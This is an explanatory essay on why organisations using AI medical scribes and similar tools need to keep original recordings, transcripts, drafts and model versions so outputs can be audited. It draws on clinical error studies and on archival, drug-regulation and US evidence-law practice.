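# Keeping the original inputs so that AI outputs can be checked after deployment

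## What checking an AI output requires

Many organisations now use AI systems to turn one kind of record into another, such as a recorded consultation into a doctor's note, an officer's camera footage into a police report, or a typed question into an answer. People then act on the new text. The organisation or its software supplier often deletes the original material soon afterwards, so anyone who wants to check the text later has to rely on whatever material remains.

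The best-studied example comes from medicine, where software called an ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a patient tells her doctor she takes 15 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, every morning. The doctor's phone records the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The doctor then reads the draft, perhaps changes it, and signs it. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that each later stage works only on what the previous stage produced, with no access to the encounter itself. So if the speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the draft will probably say 50 mg, and so will the signed note unless the doctor notices. Both are ordinary doses of prednisolone, so the number wouldn't look wrong.

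The *source record* is the original input, in this case the audio. The *output* is what the AI system produced before anyone edited it, and the *final record* is the version the doctor signed. The transcript is a source when someone checks the draft against it, but an output when someone checks the speech recognition. A *log* is a record of events in the system, such as who opened a draft and when they signed it. Some logs include the audio and the text, but others hold only names and times, and a hospital with years of such logs may have nothing to check a note against.

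*Ground truth* is whatever a checker judges the output against, and a *retrospective audit* is a check of past outputs, made after the system has been in use. The ground truth is usually the source record rather than the signed note, because a note can contain mistakes even when a professional has approved it, and a scribe that matched the note perfectly would match those mistakes too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, because a good short note leaves things out on purpose.

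### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know whether one note matches its source needs the audio and the note. In the prednisolone case, the check takes a minute of listening.

Finding out where the 50 came from also requires the transcript and the draft note. If the transcript has "fifty", the speech recognition failed. If the transcript has "fifteen" and the draft has 50, the language model introduced the error. If the draft has 15 and the signed note has 50, the doctor mistyped. An auditor with only the audio and the signed note can see that something went wrong but can't tell which of these happened.

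For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) collected the transcript, the unedited AI draft and the final note for 248 cases at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors had made 872 additions to the drafts. The content of 722 of these was in the transcripts but had been left out of the drafts, and the other 150 were not in the transcripts. An addition does not necessarily correct an error, and because the comparison started from the transcripts, it could not detect words that had been transcribed wrongly.

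A hospital deciding whether to keep using an AI scribe wants to know what proportion of its draft notes were wrong. It can estimate this by checking a random sample of notes against recordings of the visits, provided a log lists all the notes to sample from. Without recordings, people rely on memory. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate 356 of 7,545 drafts from their own visits, a median of 3.9 hours afterwards. Memory is probably a decent check on a wrong diagnosis, but a poorer one on an omitted symptom that the patient mentioned in passing, because the physician may have forgotten it too. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and suggest comparing notes with recorded transcripts in future.

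Test consultations can, to some extent, measure the error rate without involving real patients. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, did this by putting 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checking the 565 resulting notes. But such a test measures a product only on those consultations and at that date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists what can change after release: the incoming data, how users behave in response to the outputs, and what people use the system for. Suppliers also update their models. The researchers could not see a version identifier for any of the three scribes, so they could date their notes but not link them to a release. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends that buyers ask a vendor to restore the evidence behind an output from before the latest update, on the grounds that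 most audits take place after an update.

| Question | Source record | First output | Final record | Model version | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output match its source? | Yes | Yes | Only to check the signed version | No | No |
| Which step or person introduced the error? | Yes, with any transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes, to tie a fault to a release | Yes, for who edited and when |
| How often does the system err? | Yes, for a random sample | Yes, for the same sample | Only for the rate after editing | Yes | Yes, to count and sample the outputs |

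Even with all five items, auditors won't arrive at a single correct error rate. In their census of the three scribes, Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the same candidate errors under a strict instruction and then a lenient one. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. If the original conversation was kept, two auditors who disagree this much can at least go back to it and find out why.

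### Why the output alone is not enough

Suppose the patient also mentions a penicillin allergy and the draft leaves it out. If every remaining sentence is accurate, the note is identical to a correct note for a patient who never mentioned an allergy. Any test that looks only at the note must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Improving the reviewer, human or machine, doesn't solve this. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes that an omitted fact, unlike an invented claim, leaves no text to verify.

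*OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in hospital summaries, starts from the source and checks separately whether a sentence there belongs in the summary and whether the summary includes its content.

Plausible inventions raise much the same problem. "Prednisolone 50 mg" is correct for some patients, so a reader without the recording can only flag what looks unlikely and accept the rest.

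A reader can still catch some errors without the original input. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they mapped in clinical notes were stated in more than one place. If the allergy is missing from its usual heading but the plan explains why the doctor avoided penicillin, a careful reader will catch the omission. Some invented details are also obvious. Two of the three scribes in the census produced physical examinations for consultations held by telephone, and a reader who knows that it was a phone call can spot the error without a recording.

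A hypothetical example shows how much checking depends on having the source. A hospital has 1,000 notes. In 100 of them, one important fact is missing and can't be inferred from the rest of the note. Another 50 each contain one made-up statement, and the remaining 850 are fine.

A reviewer without the sources finds none of the 100 omissions, except by luck. For the inventions, we can estimate a detection rate from a study by Fox and colleagues. They gave an AI judge (a second model that reviews text) clinical passages without source documents, and physicians had marked the errors in those passages. At a setting where the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the correct passages, it caught 51.3% of the faulty ones. At those rates, a judge working on the hospital's notes would flag about 26 of the 50 inventions and 95 of the other 950 notes. With the recordings gone, nobody can tell which 26 of the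 121 flags point to an invention. A manager who took the flags at face value would report 121 bad notes, which is fairly close to the true number of 150, but about four in five of the flags would be baseless or right only by accident. The judge may also catch fewer inventions than this estimate, since an invention that fits the patient is harder to spot than a clinically wrong statement.

A reviewer who has the sources can find all 150 errors. She lists what people said and looks for each item in the note, then checks each statement in the note against the source. If she only wants the error rate, she doesn't need all 1,000 recordings. A careful check of 100 random notes would find about 15 with errors, which puts the true rate at roughly 9% to 23%.

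An AI checker that has the original input can still miss what an output leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models of that time often failed to name lines deleted from a document even when given both versions, while the models also tested on inserted lines found those easily. The same weakness appeared in the clinical tests a year later. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of AI judge the transcript and measured how often each scored a flawed note below the clean version of the same note. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted, where chance is 50%. Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in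 the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones.

At the invented hospital, that means catching about 37 of the 100 omissions and wrongly flagging 56 of the other 900 notes. This is a poor result, but a reviewer with the transcripts can clear the 56 false flags, and a more patient reviewer or a later model could still find the 63 missed omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues test a different approach. They change one fact in the source and measure whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably left the fact out. The method beat the alternatives they tried, though much of its advantage disappeared once they corrected for changes in wording. It also requires the original source, since each test edits a fact in it.

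A doctor who was in the room can check the AI draft before signing, which is a real safeguard while her memory lasts. It doesn't help a colleague who signs for a patient whom others treated. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight asymmetry" for situations where a reviewer must answer for an AI draft without the knowledge, time or authority to verify it. They developed the idea from online discussions among health workers and did not observe a hospital at work, so it is still unclear how common the situation is.

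### Faithful and true

An output is faithful if it matches its source and true if it matches the world. If the patient misremembers and reports taking 15 mg of prednisolone when the real dose is 20 mg, a note that records 15 mg is faithful but false. If the draft adds that prednisolone is a corticosteroid, which nobody mentioned, that detail is true but unfaithful. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) identifies this second kind of case, in which a correct answer includes a true detail absent from the reference, as the one where the two standards give different results. *HalluLens* (2025) traces the difference to whether the checker compares the text with the material the model had or with established knowledge of the world.

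A source record can show only whether an output is faithful to its input. In Melbourne, 150 additions to the notes were not in the transcripts. An auditor who compared the signed notes with the transcripts would mark all of them as unsupported, but a doctor may well have added something she saw or concluded but didn't say aloud, so a mismatch is a reason to ask her.

Recordings also miss information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes 100 simulated medication histories, in which patients' medicines were partly visible and only partly described aloud. A scribe with video got 98% of 2,160 details right, compared with 81% for audio only, and omissions rose from 10 to 358 without video. An auditor with only the audio could pass many of those incomplete notes as faithful, because the missing details were never in the audio. Kuhn writes that gestures,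 overlapping speech and unspoken reasoning also fail to reach the note, and cites work on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients. Transcripts are therefore less reliable as ground truth for some people than for others, and measuring the difference requires the audio.

In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an accurate transcript from a sound conclusion based on it. An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a perfect transcript if the doctor's decision was based on a scan or an earlier visit. The researchers want audits to allow a finding of "insufficient information", so that information missing from the transcript does not count against the doctor. All of this assumes that the recording is the original. Archives and courts establish this through a chain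 of custody (an unbroken record of who held it) and, for digital files, hashes (short fingerprints computed from the file).

### Why organisations delete the sources

A consultation recording contains far more than a note does, including remarks about relatives who never agreed to the recording. Every stored copy can also be stolen. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* suggests that lawyers or complaint reviewers may request recordings and transcripts. Misrai and colleagues list cost and liability among vendors' concerns about audit features. They accept that prompt deletion of the audio protects patients, but also that immediate deletion rules out any later check of the transcript. Their compromise is to keep the audio under restricted access for a short period, for instance until the clinician has validated the transcript, and then delete it permanently. The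 privacy case for deletion is much weaker for some other items in the table, such as the model's version number, which reveals nothing about the patient.

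## How archives and courts keep records trustworthy

A recording helps an auditor only if it comes from the right consultation, is complete, and has not been altered. Archivists and courts developed ways to check this for paper records and have since adapted them to digital files.

### What makes a record trustworthy

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, names four qualities of a good record. A record is authentic if its keeper can show what it is, who made it and when. It is reliable if people can trust it as a full and accurate account of what happened. It has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. It is usable if people can find it, open it and understand it within a reasonable time. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, a guide for government agencies, applies the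 same four qualities to AI-generated records.

A record can have some of these qualities and lack others. The note that gives 50 mg of prednisolone because the speech recognition misheard "fifteen" is unreliable about the dose. It is still authentic, since the doctor signed it that morning. Nobody has altered it since, and any colleague can open it. Encrypted audio whose key the supplier has lost may be a perfect account of the consultation, but nobody can listen to it.

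A record's reliability depends largely on how it was created, which is one reason archivists care so much about provenance. The principle of provenance, which French and Dutch archivists developed in the 19th century, holds that readers can only understand a record in the context of its creation. Archivists therefore keep each creator's records together, separate from everyone else's, and in their original order. A letter that reads "approved" means little on its own, but in its original file, next to the application it answers, it is evidence of a decision. Similarly, reviewers can find where an error began in a draft note if it is stored with its audio, transcript and model version, but not if it is in a folder of loose drafts.

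Archivists now also recognise that whoever decides what to keep shapes what later readers can learn. A hospital that keeps recordings only when a patient complains will have unusually many bad notes in its collection, and an auditor who mistook that collection for a fair sample would overstate the error rate.

### Destruction as a documented decision

Archives can't keep everything, so archivists judge how long each kind of record is worth keeping, which they call appraisal. The results go into a retention schedule, which lists each kind of record, how long to keep it, and what to do with it afterwards, usually destroy it or move it to a permanent archive. Because the schedule covers whole categories and is written before any particular dispute, an official who shreds one embarrassing letter and keeps the rest of the file is visibly breaking it.

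A schedule also helps document what was destroyed. In New Jersey, a state committee approves the schedules, and a state database keeps a permanent entry for each authorised disposal, according to the New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services' *Guidelines for Developing Retention and Disposition Policies for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Suppose an auditor finds no audio for a visit in March. If the hospital has a schedule and a disposal entry, she can see that it destroyed all of March's recordings on 1 July under a rule set the year before. Without them, she can't tell whether the hospital deleted the recording routinely, deleted it to hide something, or never had one because the microphone didn't work.

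Under the Australian and New Jersey guidance, AI outputs are public records like any others. An Australian agency must keep a routine financial report for the same period whether an officer or an AI system wrote it. It is harder to decide what to do with the drafts, prompts and recordings used to produce the final version.

The National Archives of Australia compares AI drafts to rough notes, and lets an agency destroy an AI transcript of a routine, low-level meeting once the formal minutes are accepted and on file. Agencies generally don't need to keep prompts either. But if staff base a decision on an output or accept it with little review, the agency may need to keep the prompts and inputs as evidence of how the output arose. An agency that can't keep inputs it has identified as necessary may have to reconsider whether AI suits the task. Staff who file an unreviewed AI transcript should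 label it as AI-generated and unconfirmed. The archive also warns that AI systems are generally poor places to store records, so agencies should export whatever they need to keep, along with the details that put it in context.

New Jersey's guidelines sort AI systems by how much they can affect people. A tool that summarises routine meetings is low impact, a public chatbot about licences is moderate, and a system that decides benefit claims is high. Under the example schedule, agencies keep prompts and outputs for seven years for high-impact systems and one year for moderate-impact ones. But the guidelines accept that storing prompts may cost too much for large systems, particularly ones that serve the public, and in that case recommend only that the agency write down its reasons for not keeping them. This exception is generous, because a fault in a large public system can affect the most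 people.

Under both sets of guidance, what to keep depends mostly on how important the matter is. That works well for reconstructing one decision, but measuring an error rate requires ordinary cases too. If a transcription tool regularly mishears speakers with a certain accent, it will also do so in routine meetings, and an agency that destroys every routine recording loses most of its chances to notice.

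### Original records in drug regulation

Drug regulators are stricter about originals. Their inspectors expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). The US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 guidance for drug manufacturers accepts a true copy in place of the original. When a laboratory analyst weighs a sample, the record must identify her, be readable, be made at the time of weighing, be the first record of the weight or a true copy of it, and be correct. An analyst who writes the weight on scrap paper, copies it into the notebook later and throws the scrap away has broken the rules even if the number is right.

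One reason for this strictness is that some firms retested a failing batch until it passed, then kept only the passing result. An inspector who sees only that result cannot detect this. A user of an AI tool could innocently do something similar by regenerating a draft until it reads well and saving only the last version. The saved draft would make the tool look better than it is.

The FDA guidance also distinguishes fixed records from ones that a reviewer can reprocess. A printed slip from a simple balance can count as the original because it contains everything the balance recorded. A printout from a spectrometer, an instrument that identifies chemicals by how they absorb light, cannot replace the electronic file, because a reviewer can reprocess the file with different settings. By that standard, the audio of a consultation is like the spectrometer file and the note is like the printout.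 ALCOA does not apply to ordinary consultations, but it shows that a large industry can work under a duty to keep originals. The duty is also limited in time, as US manufacturers must generally keep a batch's records until at least a year after the batch expires.

### From collection to courtroom

Courts have to assume that someone may have a motive to tamper with evidence. Their traditional safeguard is the chain of custody, an account of who held it, when, and what they did to it.

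Suppose the prednisolone patient is harmed and sues, and the audio is on a laptop in the consulting room. A technician first writes down the time, the place, the laptop's serial number and the name of the person who handed it over. She removes the drive and connects it through a write blocker, a device that lets her read the drive but not change it. She then copies the entire drive, including the unused space where deleted files may survive, and checks the copy against the original. She seals the drive in a numbered bag and signs the custody form. The clerk who locks the bag away also signs, as does everyone who later takes it out. The analyst who looks for the recording works only on the copy. At trial, the custody form and, if necessary, testimony from the people who signed it are evidence that the audio came from that laptop. If an entry is missing, American judges often admit the audio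 anyway and let the jury decide how much the gap matters.

The technician checks her copy with a hash. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any computer. If the drive and the copy have the same hash, they are for practical purposes identical.

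In a small example, a text file contains only a dose, the two characters "15". Its SHA-256 hash begins e629fa6598d73276. If someone changes the 5 to a 0, making it "10", the hash begins 4a44dc15364204a8. These two strings agree at only one of their sixteen positions, about what chance would produce, so comparing the hashes shows that the file has changed but not by how much. A one-character change in a thousand-page file would have the same effect. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

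Anyone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can hide a change, so the hash needs to be kept where the file's keeper can't alter it. Chained hashes are one way to make such changes detectable. A hash also can't reveal a change made before the technician calculated it. Saving the audio in another format gives it a new hash even if it sounds exactly the same. A hash doesn't always hide the content, either. Nobody can rebuild an hour of audio from 64 characters, but if a file contains only a dose from 1 to 100, anyone with the hash can find the dose by hashing each number and looking for a match.

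### Authentication under the federal rules

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to authenticate an item by producing enough evidence for a reasonable juror to conclude that it is what the party says it is. This standard is low, and testimony from someone who recognises a recording is usually enough to meet it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can also authenticate the product of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result.

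Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace live testimony for much electronic evidence. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* describes the two rules that allow this. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as the entry and exit log of a security door. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, such as a phone or a hard drive. The certificate for a copy usually reports that the copy's hash matches the original's.

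A technician could certify the copied audio of the consultation under Rule 902(14). The AI draft isn't a copy, so the hospital would probably use Rule 902(13) to certify that its scribe produced this text at this time. That certificate would not settle whether the patient takes 50 mg. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, writes more generally in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 902(13) deals with authenticity and gives no assurance of reliability.

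The wording of the rules blurs this distinction, because both Rule 901(b)(9) and Rule 902(13) refer to a process that produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the criticism that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability. It also reports a committee memo's warning that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence. The wording causes little trouble for a door log, because a system that works today will probably work tomorrow, but it causes more for an AI scribe, which can be right about one patient and wrong about the next.

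### When a party loses electronic evidence

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic evidence in federal civil cases. It applies when a party should have preserved information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost information that cannot be restored or replaced. The rule does not create a general duty to keep recordings. But once a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must suspend ordinary deletion of anything that may be relevant. Lawyers call this a litigation hold.

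Suppose the supplier of the scribe deletes audio after 30 days. The patient's visit is on 1 March, and her lawyer writes to the hospital on 20 March announcing a claim. The hospital must now tell the supplier to keep the recording. If it forgets and the supplier deletes the audio on 31 March, the judge will first ask whether another copy exists. If there is none and the loss harms the patient's case, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, such as letting her lawyer tell the jury about the deletion. The heaviest sanctions require a finding that the hospital intended to deprive her of the evidence, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge may presume that the recording was unfavourable to the hospital, instruct the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the hospital.

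If the lawyer writes on 10 April instead, the hospital has already deleted the audio on its normal schedule and faces no sanction unless it should have anticipated the claim. A short retention period can therefore remove the evidence before most patients know they have been harmed, without breaching Rule 37(e). But a legal hold can also override ordinary deletion on a huge scale, as when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chatbot conversations.

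### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the methods are reliable. A witness who isn't an expert can avoid that requirement. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The federal rules committee proposed Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's standards to AI output even when it is offered without an expert.

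The proposal has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted eight to one to publish it in May 2025, with the Justice Department against, and the comment period ran from August 2025 through February 2026. Furman reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad and a few saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that unsupported AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided to consult technical experts before taking it further. The new version would need another round of public comment.

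As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) does not list it among the amendments out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. Bellin looks to the hearsay rules for a remedy instead. The committee had thought those rules probably did not apply, because the usual answer to hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

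Under the rewritten draft's explanatory note, a judge would usually consider, among other things, which records the AI system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases good validation studies might be enough. A supplier that deletes every source will find it difficult to produce such a study from real use.

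The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. A party who alleges an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence for the claim, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a proposed list of facts that could support such a challenge, including gaps in the chain of custody and the lack of the native file (the file in its original format) when a party offers only a derivative. If the committee adopts that approach, an organisation that deletes its originals will make its remaining copies easier to challenge. The problem seems rare in federal courts so far. Only fifteen judges in a national survey reported a deepfake dispute, although a survey can't count fakes that nobody noticed.

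### Where AI outputs don't fit

All these methods work best when the item is an original or a copy of one, and an AI output is neither. The hash of a draft note has no relation to the hash of the audio, so comparing the two reveals nothing. A hospital can hash the audio, the transcript and the draft separately, and log which came from which. The hashes would later show whether anyone had altered the files. But only the log would link the audio to the draft, so a checker would have to trust whoever runs it, and would still have to listen to the recording to find out whether the draft is right.

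With ordinary software, an investigator who doubts that a file came from a certain source can often run the conversion again and compare the results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same audio may give a different note. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy in one run out of ten, and did so on the day of the visit. An investigator has the audio and the same model, but not the original draft, so she runs the model ten times. There is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten new drafts mention the allergy. If they all do, she might well conclude that the doctor deleted it.

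Rerunning the model is still useful for estimating how often it makes a certain mistake on a certain recording. But a rerun can't establish what the model wrote on 1 March, so the first draft needs to be kept along with the audio. Even with the random choice of words turned off, a rerun can differ from the first draft, because small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can occasionally change a word, and every later word depends on it.

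A rerun also requires the same model, which the supplier may have updated or withdrawn. The New Jersey Division of Revenue and Enterprise Services tells agencies to write contracts that keep outside systems available for the longest retention period involved, or to plan how to move the records to a new system. Moving the records is realistic, but it is much harder to keep a hosted language model running for seven years so that an investigator can test how it handled a particular recording. Few small agencies could negotiate that.

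## Medical scribes: errors found when the conversation is kept

Researchers can measure a scribe's errors by staging consultations, keeping every word, and comparing the notes with what people said. The studies that have done this all found that errors are common, but they differ on how common and on whether scribes mostly leave things out or mostly get things wrong.

### From conversation to signed note

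A scribe picks up the conversation through a phone, a computer or a dedicated microphone. Some products alter the audio before they transcribe it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to ask whether a product reduces background noise, boosts weak signals, or cuts long silences and interruptions. If a supplier stores only the altered audio, any remark the software cut will be missing from both the recording and the note.

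The software transcribes the audio, and some products also label who said what. The language model then usually drafts the note under a template's headings, such as history, examination and plan. Some products also add material from the patient's health record, suggest codes for the diagnoses, or write the referral letter, so one mistake in the transcript can reach several documents. Taylor and colleagues mention a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's own. Wrong speaker labels or the language model could have caused that error.

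British regulation relies heavily on the clinician to check and sign the draft before it goes into the health record. Fox and colleagues report that under July 2026 guidance from the medicines regulator, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a device. NHS England tells hospitals to keep auditing their notes, and the latest version of its guidance also requires them to obtain the supplier's error rate but sets no standard for calculating it.

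### The August 2026 census

The most detailed census of scribe errors is by Fox and colleagues at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems. They put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and collected 565 notes.

None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57 of them British clinicians talked to actors, another 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript instead and wrote two notes for each consultation, one per template. Half of the 565 notes therefore tested only the drafting stage, without speech recognition.

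The researchers then had an AI model check every note against its transcript twelve times. Eleven checks each covered one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and the twelfth covered anything else. The checks produced 13,678 candidate errors. The same model rated 7,780 of these as unimportant, and the other 5,898 went to a panel of two models from different companies. Each panel member read the whole note and transcript and was told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible case for doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

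The panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten. Some of these describe the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C, but the comparison isn't fair because only B and C processed audio.

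The six largest groups of errors account for 375 of the 618 findings. The counts and examples below come from the census, and the last column is an inference from them.

| Error | Findings | Example | Could a reader notice it without the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose the doctor specified | Probably not, as the lower dose is also plausible |
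| Patient's name or sex invented | 93 | The note calls the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | Yes, from the patient's other records |
| Spoken diagnosis missing | 53 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, and the note has only the advice | They could see the gap but not fill it |
| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date | Rarely |
| Remote history written up as an examination | 42 | A note of a telephone call reports examination findings | Yes, if they know it was a call |
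| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | An ECG still to be booked appears as performed | Yes, if they look for the result |

In one of the telephone calls, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the rash. All 42 findings of this kind came from ten consultations. Nobody knows how many other calls in the collection avoided this error, because the recordings aren't reliably labelled as remote or in-person.

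In another case, a patient with chest pain answers a question about allergies, but the answer is inaudible. Scribe B's note records an aspirin allergy. A hospital that relied on the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Anyone with the recording can hear that the answer is unclear and ask the patient again. Without the recording, the allergy looks like something the patient reported.

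A quick search of the transcript isn't always enough to catch an error. One doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed his mind and chose a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given. A checker who searched the transcript for "thumb" would find the word and might pass the note, so a proper check requires reading the whole exchange.

The headline rate probably includes some errors that a hospital's system would prevent. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name, sex and date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. That figure isn't an estimate for scribes connected to patient records, because a record can also conflict with what the patient says, and the census didn't test how scribes handle such conflicts.

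Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing what the panel had decided. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. These results suggest that most of the findings are real, though with samples this small the true share could be as low as about three quarters. The researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, the clinicians rejected one of 46 items, and the checks can't show whether this is because nearly all the items were real errors or because clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected mistake.

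Composo builds evaluation tools and benefits if buyers believe scribes need evaluating, so its findings call for some caution. The researchers used none of their own commercial products in the study, and they published their prompts, the verdicts and the transcript evidence for every finding. They withheld the notes because the suppliers' terms prohibit republishing them at length. Outsiders can therefore confirm what the patient said but not what the scribe wrote. To repeat the check, they would have to generate new notes from products that may have changed since August.

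### How the review standard changes the rate

To compare strict and lenient review, Fox and colleagues took 115 notes, about a fifth of the total, and had the harsher of the two panel models judge the 1,295 candidate errors in them again. They changed only the instruction, telling the model to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

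Suppose the patient on prednisolone also says that the tablets upset her stomach last year, and the draft records only the drug and the dose. A reviewer following the strict instruction would probably not count the omission as an error, because a short note can defensibly leave that detail out. The same reviewer might well count it under the lenient instruction.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
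|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Gentler model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Harsher model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The change of instruction turned 902 rejections into upheld errors and reversed none of the errors already upheld. So the two versions of the reviewer used different thresholds for what counted as an error, but didn't contradict each other about what was in the transcripts. The shift was largest for text under the wrong heading, where the panel had upheld 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Because a number either matches the transcript or doesn't, the verdicts on wrong doses changed less.

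The strict rate leaves out errors that both clinicians thought genuine, and the lenient rate includes matters of taste, so neither is the true error rate. The rates in scribe suppliers' own studies also depend on how errors are defined and detected. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, the rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences were accepted as correct. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%.

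A hospital choosing between two products could find that one supplier honestly reports errors in 28% of its notes and the other in 97%, even though the notes are equally good. Publishing the review instructions would help, but the hospital still couldn't convert one rate into the other, because the conversion depends on which candidates each standard accepts. It would have to apply one standard to both sets of notes, which requires the notes and the conversations. The researchers could fill three of the four rows above without rerunning anything because they had saved each model's separate verdict on every candidate.

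Such a review is cheap once the material exists. The AI searches and the panel cost about $530 for all 565 notes, less than a dollar each. With real patients, the method raises a privacy concern because it sends complete transcripts to two model providers. The researchers suggest removing identifying details first, and replacing names rather than blanking them so that a reviewer can still spot an invented one.

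### Why studies disagree about omissions

In the census, omissions made up 23.1% of the verified failures. Earlier studies put the share far higher.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, used scripts that a senior physician had edited from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's while one of two commercial scribes listened. Different residents repeated each script, which gave 44 draft notes. The residents looked for errors in the drafts, and two researchers sorted what they found. There were 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

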